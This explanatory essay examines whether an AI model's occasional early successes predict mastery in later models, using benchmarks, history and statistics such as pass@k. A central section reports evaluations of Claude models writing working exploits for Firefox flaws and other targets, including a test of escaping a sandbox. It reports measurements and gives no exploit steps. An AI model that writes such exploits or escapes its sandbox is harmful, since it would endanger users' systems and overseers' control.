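# Do early hints of a skill in one AI model predict mastery in the next?

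## What is an early hint, and what is it supposed to predict?

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, often succeed at a new kind of task a few times in a hundred before any model does it well. An early hint is a success rate that is low but too high to be luck. Developers, forecasters and safety teams commonly take such a hint as a sign that the next model will do the task reliably.

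In April 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, offered the idea as business advice in an interview published by Lenny's Newsletter (*OpenAI’s CPO on how AI changes must-have skills, moats, coding, startup playbooks*, transcribed by Metacast, 2025). He told developers whose product is at the edge of what current models can do to "keep going because you're doing something right". He said better models would arrive within a couple of months, and the product that barely worked would then work very well. He also said OpenAI's own teams spend little time building software around a model's weak spots, because they expect the next model to remove most of them.

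Others in the industry say much the same. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, advises founders in Versolexis' *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny* to look for what the model does poorly today and build for the model of six months from now. Rahul Sengottuvelu, chief technology officer of the finance company Ramp, aims three to six months ahead. In Anthropic's *Office Hours*, he says his engineers repeatedly threw away supporting software that newer models had made unnecessary. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman makes the boldest claim. According to Blockchain News' *Greg Brockman gdb shares 1 year AI progress heuristic* (2025), he posted that whatever the best models can more or less do now, they will probably do reliably a year later.

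Most of these people sell models, and Sengottuvelu was speaking on his supplier's website. They also see new models before anyone else, so they may be right, but the anecdotes behind their advice are a skewed sample. Weil's interviewer responded with the story of StackBlitz, which worked for seven years on a failing product until Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out and it suddenly worked. Founders who waited for a model that never came are less likely to tell their story on a podcast. The psychologist Gary Marcus, whom R&D World quotes as a counterweight to Brockman, says he has been hearing for 25 years that a little more data will solve the problem next year.

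### Three strengths of the claim

Suppose a model succeeds in 4 of 100 attempts at some kind of task, and somebody says that the next model will be good at it. That could mean any of the following:

- The next generation shows some improvement. Going from 4% to 8% would be enough.
- The next generation reaches majority success, meaning that it succeeds in more than half of attempts.
- The next generation reaches reliable mastery, meaning that it succeeds in at least 95% of attempts on fresh tasks of the same kind, without human help.

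Evidence for one of these is easily mistaken for evidence for another. A forecaster who has watched twenty weak skills improve has good reason to expect some improvement in the next one, but doesn't yet have evidence that it will reach 95%. Critics of AI have long called inferring eventual success from a promising start the "fallacy of the successful first step." Brockman's word "reliably" commits him to predicting something like reliable mastery within a year. It is harder to tell what level Weil's advice predicts. He told the same interviewer that a model that is right 60% of the time calls for a very different product from one that is right 95% or 99.5% of the time, so he clearly has the distinction in mind, but "great" could describe more than one of those levels.

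A product that "just barely worked" might rely on a model that succeeds in half of its attempts, in which case Weil is describing improvement from 50% upward. From here on, "early hint" means that a model succeeds more often than chance, but in fewer than about 10% of its attempts, on a defined set of tasks.

The three thresholds (10%, 50% and 95%) are conventions. Nothing special happens inside a model as it passes them, and other cut-offs would be defensible. A model that succeeds in 95% of independent attempts has only about a 36% chance of succeeding twenty times in a row. At 99.5% the chance is about 90%, so a bank might well require the higher figure. The steps between the thresholds are also less equal than they look. In log-odds (the natural logarithm of success rate divided by failure rate), the step from 50% to 95% is as large as a step from 5% to 50%, and therefore larger than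 the step from 10% to 50%.

### What changes between two generations

A model generation is a developer's next major release, and several things usually change with it. The developer spends more computing power on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The developer also changes the data, which can mean adding new material, cleaning the old, or commissioning examples of tasks that customers care about. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely.

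The remaining two changes can raise a score without any new training. One is thinking time, which is how much a model reasons before it answers. Cherny describes it as a dial running from low to maximum, with a further setting in which Claude directs a group of subordinate agents. The other is the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. So if a hint came from a model answering immediately without a scaffold, and the later success came from its successor with a scaffold and an hour to think, the scaffold and extra time probably account for some of the gain.

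Some model generations also improve more than others. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, argues in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that a new technique tends to leave room for quick gains from computing power, data and efficiency. His example is the progress from OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons before answering, to o3 about half a year later. If he is right, a hint of a skill should better predict mastery in the next model if it appears soon after a new method is introduced than if it appears after the method has been in use for a long time.

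The gap between releases has shrunk. GPT-3 was the leading language model in 2020, and GPT-4 came out in March 2023. By the time of Weil's interview, Lenny's Newsletter put the interval at three to four months for OpenAI's reasoning models, down from six to nine. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, though it is debatable whether a step from 4.5 to 4.6 counts as a new generation. At three to four months per release, Brockman's year covers three or four generations, so his forecast may require a higher level of skill than Weil's, but it allows several more rounds of training to reach it.

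### One success in a hundred

Most evidence about hints comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A well-known early benchmark, MMLU, asks multiple-choice questions on subjects from astronomy to international law. Lee (2026) recounts in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-2 scored 32.4% on MMLU, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%, after which the leading models all scored between 88% and 93%. The benchmark was then saturated, meaning that scores were too close together or too near the top to tell models apart.

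MMLU is poorly suited to detecting early hints as defined above. Random guessing scores 25%, so a score can't be both above chance and under 10%. MMLU can't show reliable mastery either, because about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, which limits a model that answers correctly to about 93%. The definitions suit tasks where a guess almost never works, such as writing a program that has to pass tests. Lee also cautions that most benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while much real work is none of these. A benchmark score of 95% therefore supports a claim about tasks like those in the benchmark, but possibly not about the job they are meant to represent.

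A low score also hides how the successes are spread. Take a benchmark of 100 tasks on which a model scores 1%. Perhaps the model has a 1% chance on every task. Or perhaps it solves one task every time and never solves the other 99. The usual way to separate these cases is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

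$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model solves every task with probability $p = 0.01$, its pass@100 is about 63%. If it always solves one task in 100 and never solves the rest, its pass@100 is 1%, and more attempts won't raise it. In the first case, reinforcement learning has occasional successes to reward on every task. In the second, the 1% may only reflect that one task was much easier than the others.

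Evaluators don't know $p$, so they estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard formula for $N$ attempts with $C$ successes:

$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain no success. One success in 20 runs gives an estimated pass@10 of 50%, because half of all groups of ten include the successful run. With no successes, the estimate is zero for every $k$, but according to the paper, this does not show that the true probability is zero. A model with a 1% chance of success on each run will fail all 20 runs about 82% of the time, so small evaluations will miss many hints.

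Real results fall between the two extremes. *Bank-World* (2026) gave AI agents 25 banking tasks and eight attempts at each. In one setting, a Claude Opus model from Anthropic solved 6 tasks on every attempt, 11 on some attempts and 8 on none. xAI's Grok solved 1 task on every attempt, 19 on some and 5 on none. Grok scores higher than Claude if a task needs at least one success in eight attempts (80% of tasks against 68%), but much lower if all eight must succeed (4% against 24%).

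Researchers treat pass@k as a measure of what a model can do. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, takes at least one success in three tries as a sign of capability and three out of three as a sign of reliability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses pass@k with many attempts to test whether a model can solve a task at all. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes pass@k as an optimistic bound. A user benefits from the one good attempt only if a person or an automatic check can tell it apart from the failures.

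### Being able and being inclined

A low success rate can mean that the skill is weak, as assumed so far, or that the model could do the task but mostly doesn't. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models capabilities and propensities with different curves. For a capability, it uses a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of success is $\sigma(a(\theta-b))$, where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the task, $a$ is the sharpness of the transition, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The chance of success always rises with ability. A system can have too much or too little of a propensity, so the paper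 multiplies a rising curve by a falling one to get a hill with an ideal band in the middle. One test item offers \$10 for certain, a 50% chance of \$30, or a 1% chance of \$500. The average payoffs are \$10, \$15 and \$5. An overcautious system takes the certain \$10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of \$500, though either might be perfectly capable of the multiplication.

To test the model, they used prompts to push six families of language models toward one extreme or the other on four propensities, including risk aversion and the habit of answering without knowing. Propensities estimated on one set of tasks predicted behavior on other tasks, and combining propensities with capabilities gave better predictions than using either alone. They made their own test questions easy so that lack of skill would rarely cause failure. This is a good design for showing that propensities matter,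 but it leaves open how much they matter on hard tasks, where early hints occur.

A forecaster should expect different things from the next model depending on whether a low score comes from inability or refusal. Suppose a model is asked for a cyberattack 100 times and writes a working one twice. If it tries every time and usually fails, the 2% is an early hint of the skill, and better training might raise it. If it refuses 98 times and succeeds the other two times, the skill may already be strong, and the next model's score will depend largely on how its developer trains it to respond to such requests. Evaluators try to tell these cases apart through elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, extra attempts or light training to bring out what a model can already do.

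### Who needs which forecast

A company planning a product usually needs the strongest version of the claim, that the next model will master the skill reliably, or at least a design that works without it. If the company plans for reliable mastery and the model succeeds only 60% of the time, it has to pay people to check the output, and the product may no longer be profitable. Even Sengottuvelu, who would rather build for the next model, concedes that Ramp's product has to work today or there won't be a business.

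Forecasters have to say whether they mean occasional or reliable success, because the two can give very different results. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR looks at 19 software tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them (roughly three-quarters) at least some of the time and four (roughly a fifth) reliably. Forecasters also can't assume that a skill won't emerge later because current systems show no hint of it. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* criticizes economists who saw that the systems of 2012 to 2019 were mostly good at prediction and assumed that prediction would remain AI's strength.

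Safety teams can have reason to act on much weaker evidence. An attacker who can try repeatedly, and can check automatically whether an attempt worked, cares more about pass@k than about the average attempt, because a 2% success rate becomes about an 87% chance of at least one success over 100 independent tries. For that kind of misuse, some improvement on an early hint may already be dangerous, so waiting until most attempts succeed would be too late. Progress can also feel sudden. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person, felt impossibly distant, then suddenly close, then suddenly past. Safeguards take time to build, and with a few months between releases, a developer may have to begin when the only evidence is a handful of successes. Some of that work will turn out to have been unnecessary, but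 that is usually less harmful than being late.

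## Which hints were followed by strong performance, and how fast?

The clearest case comes from computer security. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 6, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser's code in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity. The team then gave the model the harder job of writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to take control of a machine. They ran this test several hundred times from different starting points and spent about \$4,000, and the model succeeded twice. They called even that concerning. Given the pace of progress, they thought it unlikely that models would remain much worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them for very long.

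The next model closed most of the gap a month later. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published on April 7, reported that Claude Mythos Preview had written working exploits for the same set of Firefox flaws 181 times and had gained partial control in 29 more attempts. According to the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model, Anthropic sorted the crashes that Opus 4.6 had found into 50 categories and gave Mythos Preview five attempts starting from each. It therefore succeeded fully in 181 of 250 attempts, or 72.4%. Anthropic also ran Opus 4.6 on this formal version, so the comparison doesn't depend on the vaguer "several hundred" from March. *Firefox 147*, a third-party description of the evaluation, gives Opus 4.6's rate of full success as 0.8%, or two in 250.

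The forecast may have been easier than it looks, because some of the people who made it may already have seen what the new model could do. The April post by Carlini and colleagues describes about a month of testing, which would have started around the date of the March post, and all five people who wrote the March post also worked on the April one.

Several features of the test limit what the 72.4% means:

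- Anthropic ran the exploits against a stand-in for one part of Firefox, without the sandbox (which confines a compromised page) or the browser's other layers of defense. Ben Asher and colleagues say those layers would have stopped the exploits that Opus 4.6 wrote.
- The March runs weren't a controlled benchmark. Anthropic turned the exercise into one afterwards.
- Almost every successful run used the same two flaws, whichever category the model started from. Choosing the most promising flaw was part of the task, so the 181 successes are closer to many repeats of two tasks than to 181 different ones.

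Anthropic checked the last point by running a version without those two flaws, and Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. Across both versions, Mythos Preview could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and only unreliably. The early hint was therefore occasional success on a single flaw, which was followed by Mythos Preview's frequent success on a few.

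Anthropic has run the test on three later models, apparently with the same 250-attempt design. The results are in the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Model | Released | Working exploits in 250 attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2 | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 181 | 72.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 221 | 88.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | between June and September 2026 | 131 | 52.4% |
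| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 245 | 98.0% |

This case is among the strongest evidence that early hints predict mastery. The next release, two months after the hint, succeeded more than half the time, and the success rate passed 95% about seven months after the hint. I would still not call the last row reliable mastery as defined above, because that requires fresh tasks and each model was tested on the same Firefox crashes. Mozilla fixed the flaws in Firefox 148, so information about them was public while Anthropic was developing the later models.

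Opus 5 came out after Mythos 5 but wrote far fewer working exploits, even though it scored slightly higher on Anthropic's index of general capability (160.7 against 159.5, well within the margin of error). It got at least partial control in 87.2% of attempts, nearly as often as Mythos 5 with 90.0%, but mostly fell short at the last stage. A forecaster who had seen the 72.4% in April and predicted the result of a later, generally stronger model would have guessed too high for Opus 5.

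### The same models on other exploit tests

The Firefox test was unusually favorable because the model could choose whichever of many flaws was easiest to exploit. ExploitGym, a benchmark built by academic researchers with help from several AI companies, is stricter. Each of its 898 tasks names one known flaw, and a success counts only if the model exploits that flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with a two-hour limit and some standard protections switched off, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 tasks (1.7%) and Mythos Preview on 157 (17.5%). Counting successes through other flaws raises the totals to 36 (4.0%) and 226 (25.2%).

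Opus 4.6 had similar success rates on two tests of nominally the same skill, 0.8% on Firefox and 1.7% on ExploitGym. The newer model reached 72% on Firefox and 17% on ExploitGym, which makes the Firefox gain more than twice as large in log-odds. Knowing only that Opus 4.6 succeeded 1% or 2% of the time would therefore not have been enough to predict which result would follow. The ExploitGym result supports the claim that early hints are followed by a fairly large improvement, but not that they are followed by majority success in the next generation.

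A third benchmark, ExploitBench, tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome that runs the code in web pages, with V8's own protections switched on. In the standard setup, no Claude model before Mythos Preview produced a complete exploit for any of the flaws, so there was no early hint of full success. Mythos Preview produced one for 21 of the 41 flaws in at least one attempt. Anthropic ran the models, and the benchmark's authors checked the results and transcripts.

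ExploitBench divides each exploit into 16 steps that a program can check, and models from Opus 4.6 onward had begun to complete some intermediate steps, which was a partial hint. A forecaster who tracked only full exploits would have seen none and perhaps concluded that there was no progress. By September, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 achieved full exploits in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. This standard is harder than the one used for Mythos Preview's 21 of 41 because it counts every run separately.

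On the hardest of these tests, the successes are still only a hint of the skill. Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz evaluation gives the model a fully patched program, and the model has to find a new flaw and exploit it without any clue about where to look. Carlini and colleagues ran it from about 7,000 starting points. Mythos Preview gained full control of ten targets, while Opus 4.6 had reached the third of five severity levels only once and had never gone higher. In a revised version with about 830 starting points, Opus 5 got top scores on 4 targets, Mythos 5 on 13 and Mythos 5.1 on 17. That is a success rate of about 2% for Mythos 5.1, which can score 98% when it has a list of known crashes to choose from.

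External testers saw a similar limit in April. They had an early version of Mythos Preview attack several simulated corporate networks, and it was the first model to complete one, a task they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. But it failed on a simulated industrial control network and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, and attribute the gain to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that's right, a forecaster could not have predicted the jump by looking for security training, and would also have found it hard to predict which of these test scores would rise most.

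### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In the best-known older example, strong performance came four years after the hint. In February 2019, Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They trained it only to predict the next word of web pages, then tested it on tasks it had not been specifically trained for. Its French-to-English translations scored 11.5 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations, while the best systems trained without paired translations scored 33.5. It was surprising that GPT-2 could translate at all, because OpenAI had tried to remove non-English pages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained in the 40-gigabyte collection.

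GPT-2 was worse at summarizing news articles. With "TL;DR:" added after each article as a prompt, its summaries scored an average of 21.4 for word overlap with reference summaries, while three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0. Removing the prompt lowered GPT-2's score by 6.4 points, so the model was clearly responding to the request. Without that comparison, one could reasonably have concluded that it had no skill at summarizing.

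BLEU and word overlap aren't success rates, so the two hints measured with them don't exactly fit the definition of an early hint. GPT-2's question answering does, since the model correctly answered 4.1% of the questions in a set of real Google searches without access to documents. The smallest version of the model didn't reach 1%.

GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with more than a hundred times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues) reported a BLEU score for French to English of 21.2 from an instruction alone and 39.2 when the prompt also included example translations. GPT-3 correctly answered 14.6% of the same kind of search questions from an instruction alone and 29.9% with examples. Fifteen months and one generation after the 4.1% hint, it did much better but still got most questions wrong. Part of the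 gain came from putting examples in the prompt.

By 2023, ordinary products could translate and summarize well, which earlier models had done only weakly. *Is ChatGPT A Good Translator?* (Jiao, Wang and colleagues) found that GPT-4 translated about as well as commercial translation systems, even between distantly related languages, where its predecessor had lagged. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues), raters judged model summaries about equal to those by freelance writers. The models were from the GPT-3 family and had been further trained to follow instructions, and the study found that this training mattered more for summarizing than model size did.

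This line supports "some improvement in the next generation" and "strong performance within two." It doesn't show mastery at 95%, mainly because translations and summaries have no agreed threshold for success. People also remember this case because it worked. The GPT-2 paper reports results on many other tasks, and a fair count would have to follow all of them.

### Research mathematics

AI models went from usefully assisting mathematicians to solving open problems in about a year. In hindsight, it is easy to overstate what they could do in late 2025. That October, Kevin Weil, whose advice to founders opened the previous section, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists those problems, replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers he hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post. Finding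 those papers was useful, but it was a hint of skill at searching the literature rather than at solving open problems.

A better hint came the following month. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) collected cases in which researchers worked with the model, including four new mathematical results that the human authors checked. The results were modest, and experts chose the questions and steered the work.

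In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*). OpenAI presented it as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that AI had solved hundreds more open problems by October. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports solutions to two open problems in black hole physics, and a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the model wrote in 30 hours. Todd says he had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

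This certainly supports the first of the three strengths, but it isn't clear whether it supports the other two. "Hundreds solved" is a count of successes, and a success rate also requires the number of problems attempted. The rate matters less in research mathematics than in most jobs, because one correct proof settles a question permanently, and when a computer can check proofs, it is easy to pick out a correct one from a thousand failures. A system that solved 2% of open problems would be historic but would still be only an early hint by the definition used here. Evidence on rates has to come from tests with a fixed number of questions.

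### Benchmarks picked by a rule

All of the cases so far are ones people cite because the model later got good, which biases the sample. Choosing benchmarks by their starting scores is fairer. This section covers prominent benchmarks on which the best model scored below 10% when the benchmark appeared, and counts the months until any model passed 50%, 80% and 95%.

Six benchmarks qualify:

- SWE-bench (October 2023) gives models real software bugs from public projects, with tests that the repaired code has to pass.
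- FrontierMath (November 2024) is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check.
- Humanity's Last Exam (January 2025) has expert-level questions from many academic fields.
- ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) consists of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples.
- ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaces the puzzles with small interactive environments whose rules the model has to discover.
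- The Remote Labor Index (October 2025) gives AI agents paid freelance projects, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's.

OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use from April 2024, narrowly misses the cutoff for inclusion because the best model initially scored 12.2%. Including it would have strengthened the optimistic case, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% on a revised version in September 2025. The Firefox test is also excluded because it isn't a public benchmark and people know about it because of its result.

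| Benchmark | First best score | Months to 50% | Months to 80% | Months to 95% | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2.0% | at most 14 | about 25 | – | majority success |
| FrontierMath | under 2% | 14 to 22 | 14 to 22 | not by month 22 (94%) | majority success |
| Humanity's Last Exam | under 10% | at most 13 | – | – | majority success |
| ARC-AGI-2 | under 5% | about 9 | about 11 | – | majority success |
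| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% | – | – | – | some improvement |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | not yet (41.3% at month 13) | not yet | not yet | some improvement |

A dash means no date is well established, though a model may have reached the level. The SWE-bench times use SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of 500 tasks, on which OpenAI's o3 scored 71.7% in December 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in November 2025. The ARC-AGI-2 times are based on GPT-5.2 Pro (54%) and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think (85%). The 50% time for Humanity's Last Exam is based on Opus 4.6 with tools such as web search. Some models had passed 50% earlier, but only on the questions without images.

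Todd gives FrontierMath scores of 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so scores passed both 50% and 80% during those nine months. The Remote Labor Index row starts from the 2.5% that Mazeika and colleagues reported in the paper introducing the benchmark. The 41.3% is Claude Fable 5.2's score in Anthropic's launch results of November 2026. In the same results, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. For ARC-AGI-3, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Claude Opus 5 as easily ahead of other models, but it could have led with almost any score because all models started below 1%.

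The scores in the table rose consistently. They passed 50% on four of the six benchmarks, in between about 9 and 22 months. The Remote Labor Index, which is the closest to real paid work, is still below 50% after 13 months, though its score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. None of the six has a well-established date for reaching 95%, and even a score that high on a fixed set of questions wouldn't show how well a model does on new ones.

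Greg Brockman's one-year rule of thumb starts from a later point than a 2% score. Still, only ARC-AGI-2 clearly went from its first score to above 50% within twelve months, and 50% is far from reliable. Eighteen months to two years would have been a safer guess for reaching scores above 50% on these benchmarks.

Generations are harder to count than months, because the lead passes from one company to another and developers number their models inconsistently. SWE-bench allows a fairly clean comparison. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues report in *SWE-agent* (2024) that Claude 2 solved 2.0% of its tasks and Claude 3 Opus, from the next generation, solved 3.8% with the same simple method of finding relevant files. When they gave Claude 3 Opus a scaffold that let it browse files, edit them and run tests, it solved about 10.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three steps after Claude 2 (3, 3.5, 3.7), was the first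 Anthropic model to solve more than half the tasks, and Claude 4.5 passed 80% two steps later.

OpenAI's models moved faster on ARC-AGI-2, from about 3% with o3 to about 10% with GPT-5 and 54% with GPT-5.2 Pro. On FrontierMath, the first improvement after launch came with o3, for which OpenAI announced a score of about 25%. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, measured about 10% for the version that OpenAI released. In all of these cases the next generation improved, but its score did not pass 50%, whereas Mythos Preview's did on the Firefox test. The Firefox case was unusually fast, so it is a poor basis for guessing how quickly a typical hint will lead to strong performance.

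One reason to read even this table cautiously is that the rule selects benchmarks with low first scores, and benchmark designers often make sure that first scores are low. Humanity's Last Exam accepted a question only if leading models of the time failed it. Part of the later rise could therefore come from new models that were no better overall but failed different questions. I doubt this explains much of a rise to over 50%, but it could easily explain a few points, which is all that "some improvement" requires.

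The six rows are also not independent pieces of evidence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. The best score on every major benchmark in the set rose over time. All 28 pairwise correlations among the eight benchmarks with enough overlapping data were positive, with an average of 0.82. For the 19 models with scores on all five core tests, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

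Some of that is newer models being better than older ones, as Krakauer points out. If general progress raised all of the benchmark scores, the table mostly records a single event, so it is weaker evidence than it seems of what would happen to a new hint if progress slowed. Krakauer also found that the scores moved together less closely after reasoning models arrived in late 2024, with the common factor falling to 64% on a slightly different set of four tests. Only four models had the necessary data, so this at most suggests that hints are becoming less alike.

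The third problem is that developers like to report tests on which their new model has made progress. A benchmark on which every model scores 3% for two years gets less attention, and might never have been considered for the table. The next section looks for such cases.

### Why a saturated benchmark may not be a mastered one

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger sample of benchmarks but addresses a different question. It found that 29 of 60 text-based benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. As the study defines saturation, this doesn't show that AI has mastered half of the tasks people set it.

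Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its scores can no longer separate the best models and those models are near the highest level that anyone has observed. They take the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$, and divide the gap by an estimate of the measurement error:

$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}.$$

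Here $n$ is the number of questions. The index $S$ is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. The formula uses $\sqrt{n}$ instead of the usual $n$ so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results, but this also makes the estimated error much larger.

A benchmark can count as highly saturated under this formula even when the best score is low. Suppose that a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 30% and the fifth-best 25%. The estimated error is about 14 points, so $R$ is about 0.35 and $S$ about 0.88, which counts as highly saturated. Akhtar and colleagues say that tight clustering at a low level doesn't mean the task is solved. They call it stagnation, and say that a new kind of model can spread the scores out again. But the index doesn't distinguish stagnation from a solved task, because it uses the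 best observed score as its ceiling.

The count of 29 also depends on the choice of $\sqrt{n}$. With the ordinary formula, the example above has an error of about 3 points and an index of about 0.08, which counts as low saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues used that formula on their data, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. The study is therefore good evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but much weaker evidence that nearly half are saturated.

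Saturation is common even among new benchmarks. About 43% of those less than two years old were saturated, compared with about 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Keeping the test questions private had no detectable effect on saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions. Benchmarks written by experts stayed unsaturated longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Those with more questions also tended to be less saturated, partly because a longer test can detect smaller differences.

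Scores on a benchmark can also stop rising because some of its questions are faulty. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that some SWE-bench Verified tests reject correct solutions. Krakauer fitted growth curves to the best scores over time and estimated that they level off at about 94% on MMLU, close to the highest score its faulty questions allow, and at 92% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

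Saturation and near-perfect performance do sometimes coincide. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench security challenges that Anthropic ran, on all ten attempts at each. That result is more consistent than any in the table of six. Anthropic concluded that it can no longer learn enough from Cybench about what current models can do. The evidence that the model can solve those 35 challenges is about as strong as such evidence can be, but the same model still failed on the industrial network.

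The gap also exists outside security. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

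## Which hints were not followed by mastery?

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who in 1951 became the first full-time researcher in machine translation, called the belief that early success predicts mastery the fallacy of the successful first step. According to later writers, he argued that the distance from not being able to do something to doing it badly is usually much shorter than the distance from doing it badly to doing it well.

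The arithmetic supports him on the log-odds scale. A rise from 0.1% to 2% is a change of about 3.0, and a rise from 2% to 95% is a change of about 6.8. A forecaster who sees a model family make the first rise in a year and expects the same pace to continue should allow more than two years for the second.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) recounts how the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied Bar-Hillel's term to a broader belief, that every improvement in a program, however trivial, is progress along one line that ends in full AI. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Mitchell's own examples are also about general intelligence. People described IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as steps toward it.

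When a model writes 2 working exploits in 250 attempts, predicting that the next model will write many more is a much smaller claim than that. The monkey analogy is little help in judging this smaller claim, because a monkey that has climbed one tree, even clumsily, will probably climb others. Better tests are cases in which a machine did a job badly, or did an easy version of it, and people then waited for it to do the job well.

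The misses that people remember are the famous ones, so the cases below can show how hints fail but not how often.

### Translation after 1954

On January 7, 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. The program had 250 words and six grammar rules, and its makers had picked sentences that suited it. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that machine translation might be achieved in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

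Twelve years later, ALPAC, the US government's advisory committee on machine translation, published *Language and Machines* (1966). The committee found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much, and it saw no prospect of useful machine translation soon. It called the early translations of simple or selected text "deceptively encouraging." Most of the American funding then ended.

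The 1954 program succeeded on most of the sentences it was given, so it wasn't an early hint in the sense used here. Dostert was forecasting from an easy task to a harder one, translating ordinary Russian text. The program's success rate on that task would have been close to zero, since nearly every sentence contains a word outside the program's 250-word list.

Programs built from hand-written rules found some uses, and the US Air Force adopted one called Systran in 1970. But good general translation came from programs that learned from large collections of existing translations, a method that Dostert's team didn't have. IBM researchers developed a statistical version in the late 1980s, and Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016, about sixty years after the demonstration.

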